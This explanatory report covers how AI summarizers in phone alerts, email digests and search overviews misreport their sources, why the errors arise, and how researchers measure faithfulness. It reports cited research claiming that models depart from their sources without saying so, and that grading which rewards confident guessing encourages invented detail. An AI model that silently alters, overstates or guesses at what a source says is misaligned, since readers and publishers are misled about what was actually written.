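# When AI summaries misreport their sources: errors in news alerts, email digests and search overviews

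## What it means for a summary to be faithful

An AI summary is a short text that a language model (a program that writes by predicting likely next words) produces from a longer text by someone else, such as a newspaper, a colleague or a friend in a group chat. Users may never open the original, so they can easily mistake an error in the summary for something the original author wrote. In this report, the vendor is the company that runs the summarizing product, and the publisher is whoever issued the original text.

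The main products come in four kinds, of which phone alerts are the shortest. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's newer devices, condenses what Apple calls "long or stacked notifications", and users choose which apps it covers. Apple had shipped over 450 million iPhones able to run it by the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's market analysis *Apple Has Shipped Over 450 million Apple Intelligence-Capable iPhones* (2026). It is harder to say how many people read summarized alerts on those phones. The news site 9to5Mac reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors that most users with enabled iPhones use Apple Intelligence, but he was referring to all of its features together.

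Email digests do the same for long threads. In January 2026, Gmail began summarizing the key points of emails with dozens of replies, free to everyone, starting in English in the US. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, but fewer people may read the summaries.

A search overview is an AI-written answer that a search engine places above its results. Google's version, AI Overviews, had over 2.5 billion monthly active users in May 2026, according to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in *I/O 2026* (2026). An outside survey makes Google's figure believable. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), from a journalism research centre at Oxford, 54% of respondents across six countries recalled seeing an AI-generated search answer in the past week. Google has since joined AI Overviews to AI Mode, its conversational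 search, as Pichai announced in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), so search overviews are getting hard to distinguish from chatbots.

Far fewer people use news assistants, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Perplexity when asked about the news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source of news. Of those who use them for news, 34% ask for summaries.

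### Faithful and factual

A summary's source is the text that the product received or retrieved to shorten. For a phone alert, that is the notification, not the full article behind it. A claim is a statement that can be checked by itself, and one sentence often contains several. "The mayor resigned on Tuesday over a housing scandal" contains at least three: that the mayor resigned, when, and why. To score a summary, researchers typically split it into claims and have a person or program (a checker) compare each one with the source.

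A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it, whether or not the source is right. It is factual if its claims are true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as unfaithful if any stretch of words in it lacks support in the document, though it accepts paraphrases and anything that follows from the document. Under this test, even a harmless phrase like "President Obama" is unfaithful if the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting them.

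Faithfulness and factuality come apart in both directions. Suppose a newspaper misprints the date of an election and a phone alert repeats the wrong date. The alert is faithful and false, and the mistake is the newspaper's. For the reverse case, Maynez and colleagues have a nice example. They gave several systems a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One system added that the election was in 2016. It was, but the article did not give the year. (The same summary called him Zac Goldwin and had him seeking Labour's nomination, so the date was one of the few things it got right.)

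True additions like this are possible because a model draws on both the text in front of it and what it absorbed in training. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, show how the two can conflict, using the example of a source about "Paris 2024" and a model whose memory favours "Tokyo". Following memory produces an error if the source is right. If the source is wrong, it may produce a correction, but a user who asked what the document claims and isn't told about the correction never learns that the document was wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), whose experiments included a comparison of 19 models across three task formats, argues that alignment training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour to its makers' wishes, causes models to depart from their sources in this way without saying so.

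Maynez and colleagues thought that a true addition should not count as an error, because a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should reflect some understanding of that audience. They also acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus. However, over 90% of the outside information that their own systems added was wrong, which weakens the case for allowing additions. That rate has probably fallen, since newer models contain more knowledge. But if a product shows its text under a publisher's name, an addition attributes to the publisher something it didn't say, even if it is true. The strict standard therefore seems right for alerts and digests. The choice is harder for search overviews, because a person who types a question into Google mostly wants the true answer, and a faithful summary of a bad web page is no use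 to them.

### Four ways to fail

Here is an invented news item from an invented newspaper, the *Northport Courier*:

> Calder Line will stop its evening ferries between Northport and Skerry Island from Monday while engineers inspect a cracked hull plate on one of its two boats. Morning ferries will run as normal. The company expects to restore the evening service within ten days.

And here are four bad summaries of it.

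| Failure | Summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claim | Calder Line to stop all Skerry Island ferries from Monday | Morning ferries will run |
| Claim absent from the source | Evening ferries to stop from Monday after collision cracks hull | The article gives no cause for the crack |
| Omission | Engineers to inspect cracked hull on Skerry Island ferry; morning ferries as normal | The cancelled evening ferries are the news, and they are missing |
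| Misattribution | *Skerry Gazette*: evening ferries to stop from Monday | The *Courier* ran the story, and the *Gazette* did not |

An unsupported claim can either contradict the source or be absent from it, meaning that the source has nothing for or against it. The two kinds have to be checked differently. One sentence of the article is enough to refute "all ferries", but to show that the summary invented the collision, a checker has to read the whole article and find no mention of one. Even then, a collision may have happened.

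Omission, where the summary leaves out something important, is an odd kind of failure because the summary in the table is faithful, in that the article supports every claim it makes. A claim-by-claim check would find no errors, but a reader who took the morning boat to the island would find no boat home. Every summary leaves things out, so calling an omission a failure requires a judgement about what mattered, and reasonable people will differ on that more than on whether the morning ferries run.

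Misattribution means crediting a claim to a publisher or page that did not make it. The claim itself may be true, as in the table. If it is false, readers are misled about both the facts and the source, as when an Apple alert in December 2024 carried a false headline under the BBC's name.

Researchers often sort errors by another rule, which is easy to confuse with this one. Maynez and colleagues called an error intrinsic if the system garbled material from the document and extrinsic if it brought in material from outside. One of their systems described Sadiq Khan, who appears in the Goldsmith article as Labour's candidate, as a former mayor of London. They classed this error as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but does not confirm the claim. An intrinsic error need not contradict the source. Recent studies tend to classify claims directly by their relation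 to the source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), for instance, labels each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

### Copying and rewriting

Extractive summarization copies whole sentences from the source, while abstractive summarization writes new ones. A summary can fall anywhere between the two, and its word overlap with the source is a rough measure of where. In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) took 50 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by journalists and found that 39% of the wording in the summaries was new. The figure was 17% for 50 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, whose summaries are longer.

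*FEQA* (2020), which collected human judgements on sentences from machine summaries, found that nearly copied summaries were significantly more faithful than freely rewritten ones. Two of the systems made faithfulness errors in more than half of the sentences they wrote in the BBC's one-line style. The judges also agreed less about the rewritten summaries, which suggests that rewriting makes errors harder to catch as well as more common.

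Copying whole sentences from a source is safer, but the resulting summary can still be bad. "Morning ferries will run as normal", for example, is a verbatim sentence from the *Courier* and a terrible summary. Copying single words protects even less against errors. Maynez and colleagues had people assess four systems, and the one with a built-in mechanism for copying words added outside material least often (in 63.3% of its summaries) but garbled the article's own material most often (in 19.9%). When summarizing an article that mentioned UKIP, Goldsmith and the mayoralty, this system announced the election of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as mayor.

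Products write new sentences mostly because the source often has no suitable sentence to copy. No single message in a forty-message group chat sums up the rest. An email thread may reach its decision across five replies, and a search overview has to answer a question that no single page addresses in those terms. A copied sentence can also be too long. The first sentence of the ferry story has 27 words, which is a lot for a lock screen. The case for rewriting is weakest for a single news alert, because a journalist has already summarized the story in a line.

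### From 2020 to now

Well before these products reached the public, researchers had found invented content in most machine-written news summaries. Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles, with three annotators to each summary. For the four systems tested, between 73% and 79% of summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported by the article. But so did 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries. Those were the opening sentences of the articles, cut off from the rest, and an opening sentence often contains facts that the article does not repeat. The systems had therefore learned from examples full of unsupported detail. The researchers presumed, without checking, that the journalists' additions were true, while the machines' additions were nearly all false. The machines also misreported the article's own contents in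 17% to 20% of summaries, compared with 7.4% for the journalists.

Current products prompt a general-purpose model to summarize the text instead of training one on BBC opening lines, and the results are much better. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* evaluates web browsers with a built-in model, and the 2020 systems were not accurate enough to earn a similar title. The study's checker was also a model, GPT-5.5, but this is less worrying because its labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences.

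Models still add unsupported claims when they summarize harder material. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), three models summarized clinical trial records for different audiences, and all three regularly added claims that could not have come from the record. The test is good evidence that the problem persists, but a single annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs, so it gives a poor estimate of how common the problem is.

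### The common pipeline

The four kinds of product work in much the same way. Software first selects the text to summarize. On an iPhone, it uses notifications from the apps the user has chosen, and in Gmail it uses the thread. Search overviews and news assistants have to find their sources. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini models write AI Overviews from indexed web pages. If this first step fetches a joke page or misses the one page that matters, a faithful summary will still mislead.

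The software then puts the text into a prompt, the model's input, along with an instruction. The instruction can be as simple as the basic one in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, "Below is a document. Summarize it in one sentence." Grounding means giving a model retrieved text and having it answer from that text. Prompt length is limited, and the experiments in that paper cut the input to some models at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so those models received nothing beyond that point.

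Next, the model generates the summary one token at a time. The system does not compare the finished sentences with the source unless the vendor adds a separate check.

Finally, the product displays the summary under a name or logo. A search overview comes with links to its source pages. A summarized phone alert appears with the icon of the app that sent the original, so a newspaper's logo can appear beside a sentence that no one at the newspaper wrote. 9to5Mac found that a test version of iOS 26 set summarized text in italics but added the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" only for news apps.

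## How false claims enter a summary

A summary can include claims that aren't in the article, even though the model has the article in its prompt while it writes. This happens because of how the model picks its words.

### One word at a time

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Write x for the prompt, which contains the source, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the summary. The probability of the whole summary is a product with one factor per token:

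p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor in the formula is the probability of a token given the source and the summary so far. Training also shapes these probabilities, and the formula doesn't restrict the model to words that the source supports.

Suppose a news item reports that peace talks will resume in Genoa, and the summary so far reads "Peace talks to resume in". Geneva hosts far more peace talks than Genoa, so the model's training favours "Geneva". The numbers below are invented. The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 1.

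| Next word | Probability without the source | Factor from the source | Probability with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 0.400 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Genoa | 0.002 | 150 | 0.39 |
| Anything else | 0.598 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The source makes Genoa nearly 200 times as likely as before, but Geneva is still more likely. Zhang and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (no shift) to 1, to measure how far a source shifts the next-word probabilities. In this example it is about 0.36. So a wrong word doesn't prove that the model ignored the source, which may have had a large effect but not one large enough to make the right word the most likely.

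The model's choice of word then depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so it would write Geneva every time. If the source's factor for Genoa were 400 instead of 150, Genoa would lead by 64% to 32%. The model would then write the correct city every time at temperature 0, but if it sampled words at their unadjusted probabilities, it would still write Geneva in about a third of its summaries. Each word also depends on the words before it, so one error can lead to others, as when "Switzerland" becomes a likely continuation after "Geneva".

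The cause of an error in a summary is easy to guess but much harder to confirm. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change one thing, such as a name in the source, and see whether the output changes too. Some of the explanations below are supported by such experiments, while others are guesses based on outputs.

### Memory against the text

To test whether a model's memory (what it learned in training) can override a text, researchers put a false statement in the text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 models things like "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for Poland's capital. They used 47,299 such prompts about capitals and smaller sets about athletes, authors, companies and languages. On average, the models gave the memorized answer 24% of the time, ranging from 7% for company headquarters to 58% for official languages.

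This intervention shows that a model's memory can override the text. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens in practice, because the rate is very unstable. Rewording the question alone moved it by up to 95 percentage points in one model. All 31 models followed the text more when the planted falsehood came in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens instead of a bare sentence. That is encouraging for summaries, since a news article is a fluent passage.

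Earlier studies disagreed sharply on how often models follow a supplied text when it conflicts with what they have memorized. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the quality of the planted text. In one study, models kept the memorized answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage. In another, which used fluent passages arguing for the false answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. A plausible false passage also cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that called for the model's own knowledge.

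These tests use short questions, but *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024) applied the same idea to summaries. It replaced names in news articles and counted how often the summaries used the new name instead of the original. Summarizers trained partly on altered articles used the new name at a high rate, so training can at least weaken a model's tendency to rely on memory.

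Models also read less well when the names in a document are unfamiliar. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions for each, and on ten versions of each introduction that kept the logic but used invented names, dates and numbers. All nine models did worse at reasoning about the invented versions, by up to 15.7 points on one type of question. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7 points even on questions whose answers the document stated outright. When the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so confusion with remembered facts does not explain most of the errors. If this carries over to summaries, a model will summarise text about the Apollo programme better than text about a parish council or messages from a group chat, where it has never come across any of the people.

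Search overviews and news assistants may disregard their sources entirely more often than alerts and digests do. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *FaithLens* that errors in summaries are typically subtle distortions of the text, whereas answers built on retrieved pages often ignore the pages.

### Old facts and new ones

Outdated memory is a particular problem when models summarize news, because news reports what has changed. Fouilhé and colleagues mention that Argentina's footballers were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model that finished training before that final might wrongly add "world champions" when summarizing an article about Argentina's next match. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) tested summarizers on BBC and CNN articles from after 2019 that contradicted the models' stored knowledge, because models tend to fall back on that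 knowledge when the two conflict.

A model may produce an old fact even when it has the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines questions about who currently holds a position, using only cases where the model has been shown to be able to produce the newer name. The models still often gave the older name when asked in the ordinary way. The researchers then used activation patching, which copies a model's internal state from one run into another. They took the state from a run whose prompt contained a cue about time and inserted it at a single layer (one of the processing steps a model applies in sequence). This changed the outdated answer in 72–85% of cases.

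That is strong causal evidence that the preference for an old fact arises in a particular part of the model, and not simply because the model lacks the newer one. It doesn't quite show what happens in a summary, because in these tests the newer fact came from the model's memory and not from a document.

In more observational work inside models, Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts each layer's output into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. They tracked the gap between the answer in the text and the memorized answer, and in every model family they tested, the two separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. They also cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which components that had favoured the text switched to favouring memory, and the reverse, after a slight change in the degree of conflict. A vendor therefore may not be able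 to control which answer a model gives by turning down one set of components.

### Filling a gap

Sometimes the grammar of a summary requires a detail that the source doesn't give. It is awkward in English to write three sentences about a nurse without a pronoun, so a model has to choose one, and if the source doesn't indicate which to use, the choice depends on the model's training.

In *ProText*, Apple researchers Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts by 100 native English speakers, each as journalism and as comedy. The texts used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for the main person. The models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time when the source said "he" or "she", but they commonly added a gender when it said "they" or used no pronoun. For people in stereotyped roles, the added gender followed the stereotype. A social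 worker with no pronoun became "the nice lady", and someone who had strayed onto national park land while hunting became a man. Another text mentioned meeting "Mr. Jackson next door" and called him "they", and the rewrite changed him into a whole family.

This comes close to an intervention because the researchers controlled which cues each text contained, though they compared different texts rather than edited versions of the same one. The task was also rewriting, not summarizing, and its comic prompt encouraged invented details. But summaries can also add details that the source doesn't support. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit of Apple's summarizing model, found that 77% of summaries of ambiguous texts tied an unclear pronoun to one profession.

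A model can also add a name when the source gives only a role. If an article mentions "the finance minister" and the model learned that minister's name in training, the name is a likely next word in the summary. It may be correct, though the article doesn't support it, or it may be out of date because the minister has recently resigned.

### Losing the word that mattered

In late 2024, an Apple notification summary turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". The journalist Ken Schwencke spotted the error, and Willison (2024), a software developer, recorded it on his blog.

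A summary can keep all but one of the words that carry the news and still make a false claim. Shortening is usually safe because most descriptive words can be dropped without making a sentence false. If "a rusty ferry sank" is true, so is "a ferry sank". But words such as "alleged", "not", "denies" and "warrant for" change what the source is claiming, so removing them leaves a claim the source never made. A summarizer that drops them like ordinary descriptive words will be right about most sentences and badly wrong about a few, disproportionately those about crime, courts and death.

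A tight length limit should make a model more likely to drop qualifiers, because cutting "warrant for" saves two words. Training may have the same effect if sentences about arrests are more common in the training data than sentences about warrants. Both explanations are guesses based on the output. Summarizing the same headlines at several lengths and counting the lost qualifiers would test the first.

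*Cross-lingual Cross-temporal Summarization* (2023) comes closest to an experiment on how these errors arise. Researchers altered stories by swapping names, leaving things out or negating statements, then had ChatGPT summarize them. It handled the negations worst. One explanation they offer is that a negation changes the logic of a story and so demands more reasoning from a model that is also drawing on what it learned before. This is weak evidence at best, because the test used only six documents for each kind of alteration and the model is long out of date.

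### Merging

When a source mentions two people, a model can attach the wrong name to an action, because both names appear in the text and only the sentence structure shows who did what. *CLIFF* (2021) reports that over 55% of the errors in which a system garbled its source's own material involved named entities, such as people and places. In its example, an article about a rare owl found starving in Flintshire also mentions Bettisfield, and the sentence reads just as well with the second place name in place of the first.

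A summary can also mix in what the model learned in training. One system that Maynez and colleagues tested wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor of London. The name looks like a cross between Zac Goldsmith, who was in the article, and Nigel Farage, who led UKIP at the time.

Products that combine several texts have more opportunities to introduce false claims. *Where did you get that?* (2025) tested summaries for analysts with supporting passages attached. Its evaluators noted one summary whose second supporting passage was about a different fire, and they repeatedly recorded shifts in time that made a summary inconsistent. These are individual notes and can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

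*NTS-CoT* (2026) reports how often errors occur when a model builds timelines from many news reports. The model first summarizes each article, then merges the summaries that belong to the same date. Volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6% of 1,500 single-article summaries. In the 300 merged summaries, the reported problem was missing information, which affected 23.7%. Most of the measured false content therefore arose before merging. Merging itself could plausibly create false claims, and there are good examples of this, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

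### From one trial to everyone

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial in which the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

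Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three changes: from a specific group to people in general, from past tense to present, and from a description to a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the models were simply asked to summarize those abstracts, the count was 19 for Claude 2, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

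The pattern is clear, but these numbers overstate how often a reader would be misled. In one example, the summary said weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity, where the abstract said "was associated", and few people would call that an error. A summary also counted as broad if it contained even one such conclusion, so longer summaries had more chances to be counted that way.

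Two of the results come from changing the set-up, so they provide some evidence about causes. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, which suggests that many of these conclusions came from random sampling rather than from the model's most likely wording. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds. The researchers compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant, but they say the comparison is untested. Current models may react differently because the study's last tests took place in March 2025, and even then the instruction slightly helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

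### Long inputs

Long sources mostly lead to omissions rather than false claims. For *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, from short chats to meetings and screenplays that averaged more than 10,000 tokens. GPT-4o's summaries included 80.2% of the key facts from customer-service chats but only 36.5% of those from meetings. However, the source conversations supported 97.6% of the facts in its meeting summaries, compared with 93.9% in its summaries of everyday chats of about 215 tokens.

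Surprisingly, the shortest and simplest texts produced the most unsupported claims. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to everyday chat being informal and open-ended. That fits with gap filling, since friends leave a lot unsaid. But the meetings and the chats differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause.

Some omissions are serious. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists who read summaries of life interviews found that the summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the speaker's brother.

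Some experimental evidence suggests that the distance between a planted falsehood and the question matters. Fouilhé and colleagues separated the two with a paragraph of plant biology. With 128 tokens of this filler, one older model went from following the text 29% of the time to 93%. In some newer models, the same filler lowered the rate by as much as 38.8 points. Irrelevant text clearly changes how much a model relies on the source, but the direction of the change was unpredictable.

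### What training rewards

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that the usual tests reward guessing. This may explain why a model writes "Geneva" or "the nice lady" when it could leave the detail out. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

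A penalty changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and guessing pays only above 90% confidence. Ordinary grading amounts to setting t at 0.

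The paper's second argument, about the first stage of training, explains why a model's guesses are often bad when it fills gaps from memory. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after that stage, even if every document it read was accurate.

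Kalai and colleagues point out that access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded when the search finds no answer. A summarizer, unlike someone sitting an exam, can leave out a doubtful detail without saying "I don't know". But the incentive should return if graders reward full and confident summaries, as they may well do. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained to imitate those raters inherit the preference. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect the same cause behind the broad conclusions they found in AI summaries. I find the argument convincing as a general account of overconfidence, but none of these works tested whether changing the grading changes the summaries.

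The effects of alignment training also vary between models. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* attributes models' departures from their sources to this training. But when Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training, they found that it made memorized answers 20.9 points more common in one version of Mistral's Ministral-3 and 12.7 points less common in Alibaba's Qwen3. The damage must therefore come from something specific in the training recipe.

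Training examples, as well as rewards, can lead a model to add details. Early systems learned to do this from journalists' one-line BBC summaries, and a model trained on those summaries can keep doing it when it summarizes other articles. When Katwe and colleagues gave CNN and *Daily Mail* articles to a model trained on the BBC summaries, 25% of the wording in its summaries was new, compared with 3% for a model trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries. New wording isn't necessarily false, and the two models differed in other respects, so this result only suggests that the tendency carries over.

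### Larger models and reasoning models

The evidence on whether larger models make fewer of these errors seems contradictory. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, larger models tended to give more memorized answers (rank correlation 0.53). In Zhou and colleagues' tests, larger models generally wrote more faithful summaries. The share of supported claims rose from 92.9% for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to 94.2% with 14 billion and 95.3% with 235 billion.

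Both can be true. A small model sometimes follows a false text only because it has nothing in memory that contradicts it, and several of the smallest models in the first study couldn't say who wrote any of the books in the test. Most articles also don't contradict what a model has stored, so a larger model's better reading usually matters more. The exception would be an article that reports a change in something well known, where a larger model may have more contrary knowledge to overcome.

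Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are a cleaner comparison because some developers release the same model with and without reasoning. These are the relevant pairs from Zhou and colleagues, with DeepSeek's two closely related models added:

| Model | Completeness without reasoning | Completeness with reasoning | Faithfulness without reasoning | Faithfulness with reasoning |
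|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9% | 56.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2% | 60.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3% | 61.7% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 60.1% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 95.7% |

Reasoning helps a model find what matters, but it either has no effect on the model's faithfulness or slightly reduces it. I wouldn't make much of the reduction, because most of the differences are half a point or less and the checker was itself a model, with a balanced accuracy of 87% against human labels (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims).

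Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, seem to disagree, since the reasoning model GPT-5 was the most faithful in their tests on eight datasets. But they compared it with GPT-4.1, and Zhou and colleagues also scored GPT-5 above GPT-4.1 (96.4% to 95.2%), though about level with GPT-4o (96.3%). GPT-5 differs from both models in much more than reasoning, so neither comparison shows that reasoning caused the gain. When Yuan and Zhang prompted GPT-4.1 to reason explicitly, in various ways, its summaries often became closer to the human-written ones but less faithful to the source. Giving the reasoning models a larger thinking budget didn't reliably help either, and sometimes made the summaries less consistent with the source.

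All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors probably do better. The summaries in Zhou and colleagues' study contained about 22 facts on average. Even if 96.4% of facts were supported, 55% of 22-fact summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim, assuming errors were independent. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, and a one-line alert has far fewer facts to get wrong.

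## How faithfulness is measured

The oldest automatic scores for summaries don't use the source at all. They compare a machine's summary with a reference summary, which is one that a person wrote for the same text. ROUGE, the most common of these scores, counts shared words or short runs of words. Its simplest version is

ROUGE-1 recall = (reference words that also appear in the summary) / (all words in the reference)

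Suppose the reference summary for the ferry story is "Evening ferries to Skerry Island stop from Monday for hull checks". The summary "Morning ferries to Skerry Island stop from Monday for hull checks" matches 10 of the 11 words and scores 0.91, but gets the key fact wrong. "No late sailings between Northport and the island after Sunday while engineers examine a cracked plate" is accurate but scores only 0.09, because "island" is the only word that matches.

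ROUGE scores also depend on style. Katwe and colleagues ran the same models on two sets of articles. On BBC articles, Pegasus, a model trained on the BBC's one-line summaries, scored 0.48, while BART, which took about 97% of its wording from the articles, scored 0.20. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, Pegasus scored 0.20 and BART scored 0.39. Each time, the model whose style was closer to the journalists' reference summaries scored higher. Maynez and colleagues also found that most of the BBC reference summaries contain details missing from the articles, and a machine summary that includes the same details gets a higher ROUGE score.

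BERTScore replaces exact matching with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning in context, so that "ferries" and "sailings" count as close. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) notes that it has outperformed word overlap in many studies. But like word overlap, it can give a high score to a summary that changes "morning" to "evening", because those words are also close in meaning. Malin and colleagues also found that word overlap tracked human judgements well when the right answer was a short phrase. A short answer such as a date can be written in only a few ways, so a correct one is more likely to match the reference wording.

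### Does the source imply the sentence?

An entailment model, trained on many labelled pairs of texts, takes the source and the summary and outputs the probability that the first implies the second. FactCC, an early checker of this type, labels each sentence of a summary as consistent with the source or not. Katwe and colleagues point out that this gives a slightly loose paraphrase the same label as a complete fabrication.

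Most of the labelled pairs are short, so long articles cause trouble. One common fix compares a summary sentence s with every sentence d of the source and keeps the best match:

score(s) = the highest value, over all d, of P(d implies s)

This produces false alarms when a claim combines details from separate sentences. "Calder Line expects its evening ferries to Skerry Island back within ten days" is faithful to the ferry story, but no single sentence implies it, because the company and the island are in the first sentence and the ten days are in the third. Entailment models also handle small distortions poorly, according to Si and colleagues.

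*FEQA* scores a summary using questions. One program writes questions whose answers are phrases in the summary, another answers them from the article, and the score measures how well the two sets of answers match. This method is good at catching a wrong name or number, but it is likely to miss a dropped "alleged", because "Who took the money?" has the same answer with or without that word.

### Counting supported claims

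Splitting a summary into claims allows partial credit and shows where the error is. If a summary contains N claims and the source supports S of them, then

share of supported claims = S / N

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used one model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, both to extract claims and to check them. The model first rewrote each overview as a list of single facts, replacing pronouns with names so that each fact could stand alone. In a second prompt, it received that list and the text of the pages the overview cited, then gave each claim one of five labels and quoted the passage it had relied on. "Clear" and "vague" both count as supported. "Ambiguous" means that the cited pages disagree, and "incorrect" means that one of them contradicts the claim. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the cited page described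 a loop around it without entering orbit. "Omitted" means that the claim is absent from the cited pages, not that the overview left something out.

Two annotators checked the first step on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts, about one in six, which the second step therefore couldn't check. The annotators then re-labelled 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The two wrong verdicts were both too generous, one among the 20 labelled "clear" and one among the 20 labelled "vague". Those two labels cover 89% of all claims. If 5% of the claims under them were in fact unsupported, the audit's overall rate of unsupported claims would rise from 11.0% to 15.5%, and a sample of 40 verdicts is too small to rule that out.

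The share of supported claims doesn't account for omissions, so Zhou and colleagues scored completeness separately. Padding also inflates the share. A summary with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 90%, and adding ten claims that no one could dispute would raise the score to 95% without correcting the error.

Splitting does little to make the verdicts more accurate. Si and colleagues tested ten checkers with and without it, and each checker's average score changed by half a point or less. Splitting is useful because it helps locate the error and makes it possible to compute the share.

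### Checking the links

Search overviews and news assistants attach links to their sentences, and a sentence can have the wrong link even if some other page supports it. Two formulas cover this:

citation recall = (statements that their own citations fully support) / (statements that need a source)

citation precision = (citations that support the statement they are attached to) / (all citations)

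An answer might have four sentences and five links. The first sentence has one link that supports it and one that is irrelevant. The second and third each have one supporting link, and the fourth links to a page that doesn't mention the subject. Three of the four sentences are supported, so recall is 75%. Three of the five links are supporting, so precision is 60%. An answer with no links has zero recall and undefined precision. Neither formula tests whether the cited pages are accurate.

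*Measuring Google AI Overviews* uses a less strict test than citation recall. It compares each claim with all the pages that an overview cites, typically eight, so a claim linked to the wrong page still counts as supported if another cited page backs it up. That makes it a good measure of whether Google's system made things up, but a reader who clicks on the link beside a claim may not find support for it there.

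### Trained checkers and model judges

A trained checker is a model built for this one job. It receives a document and a claim and estimates

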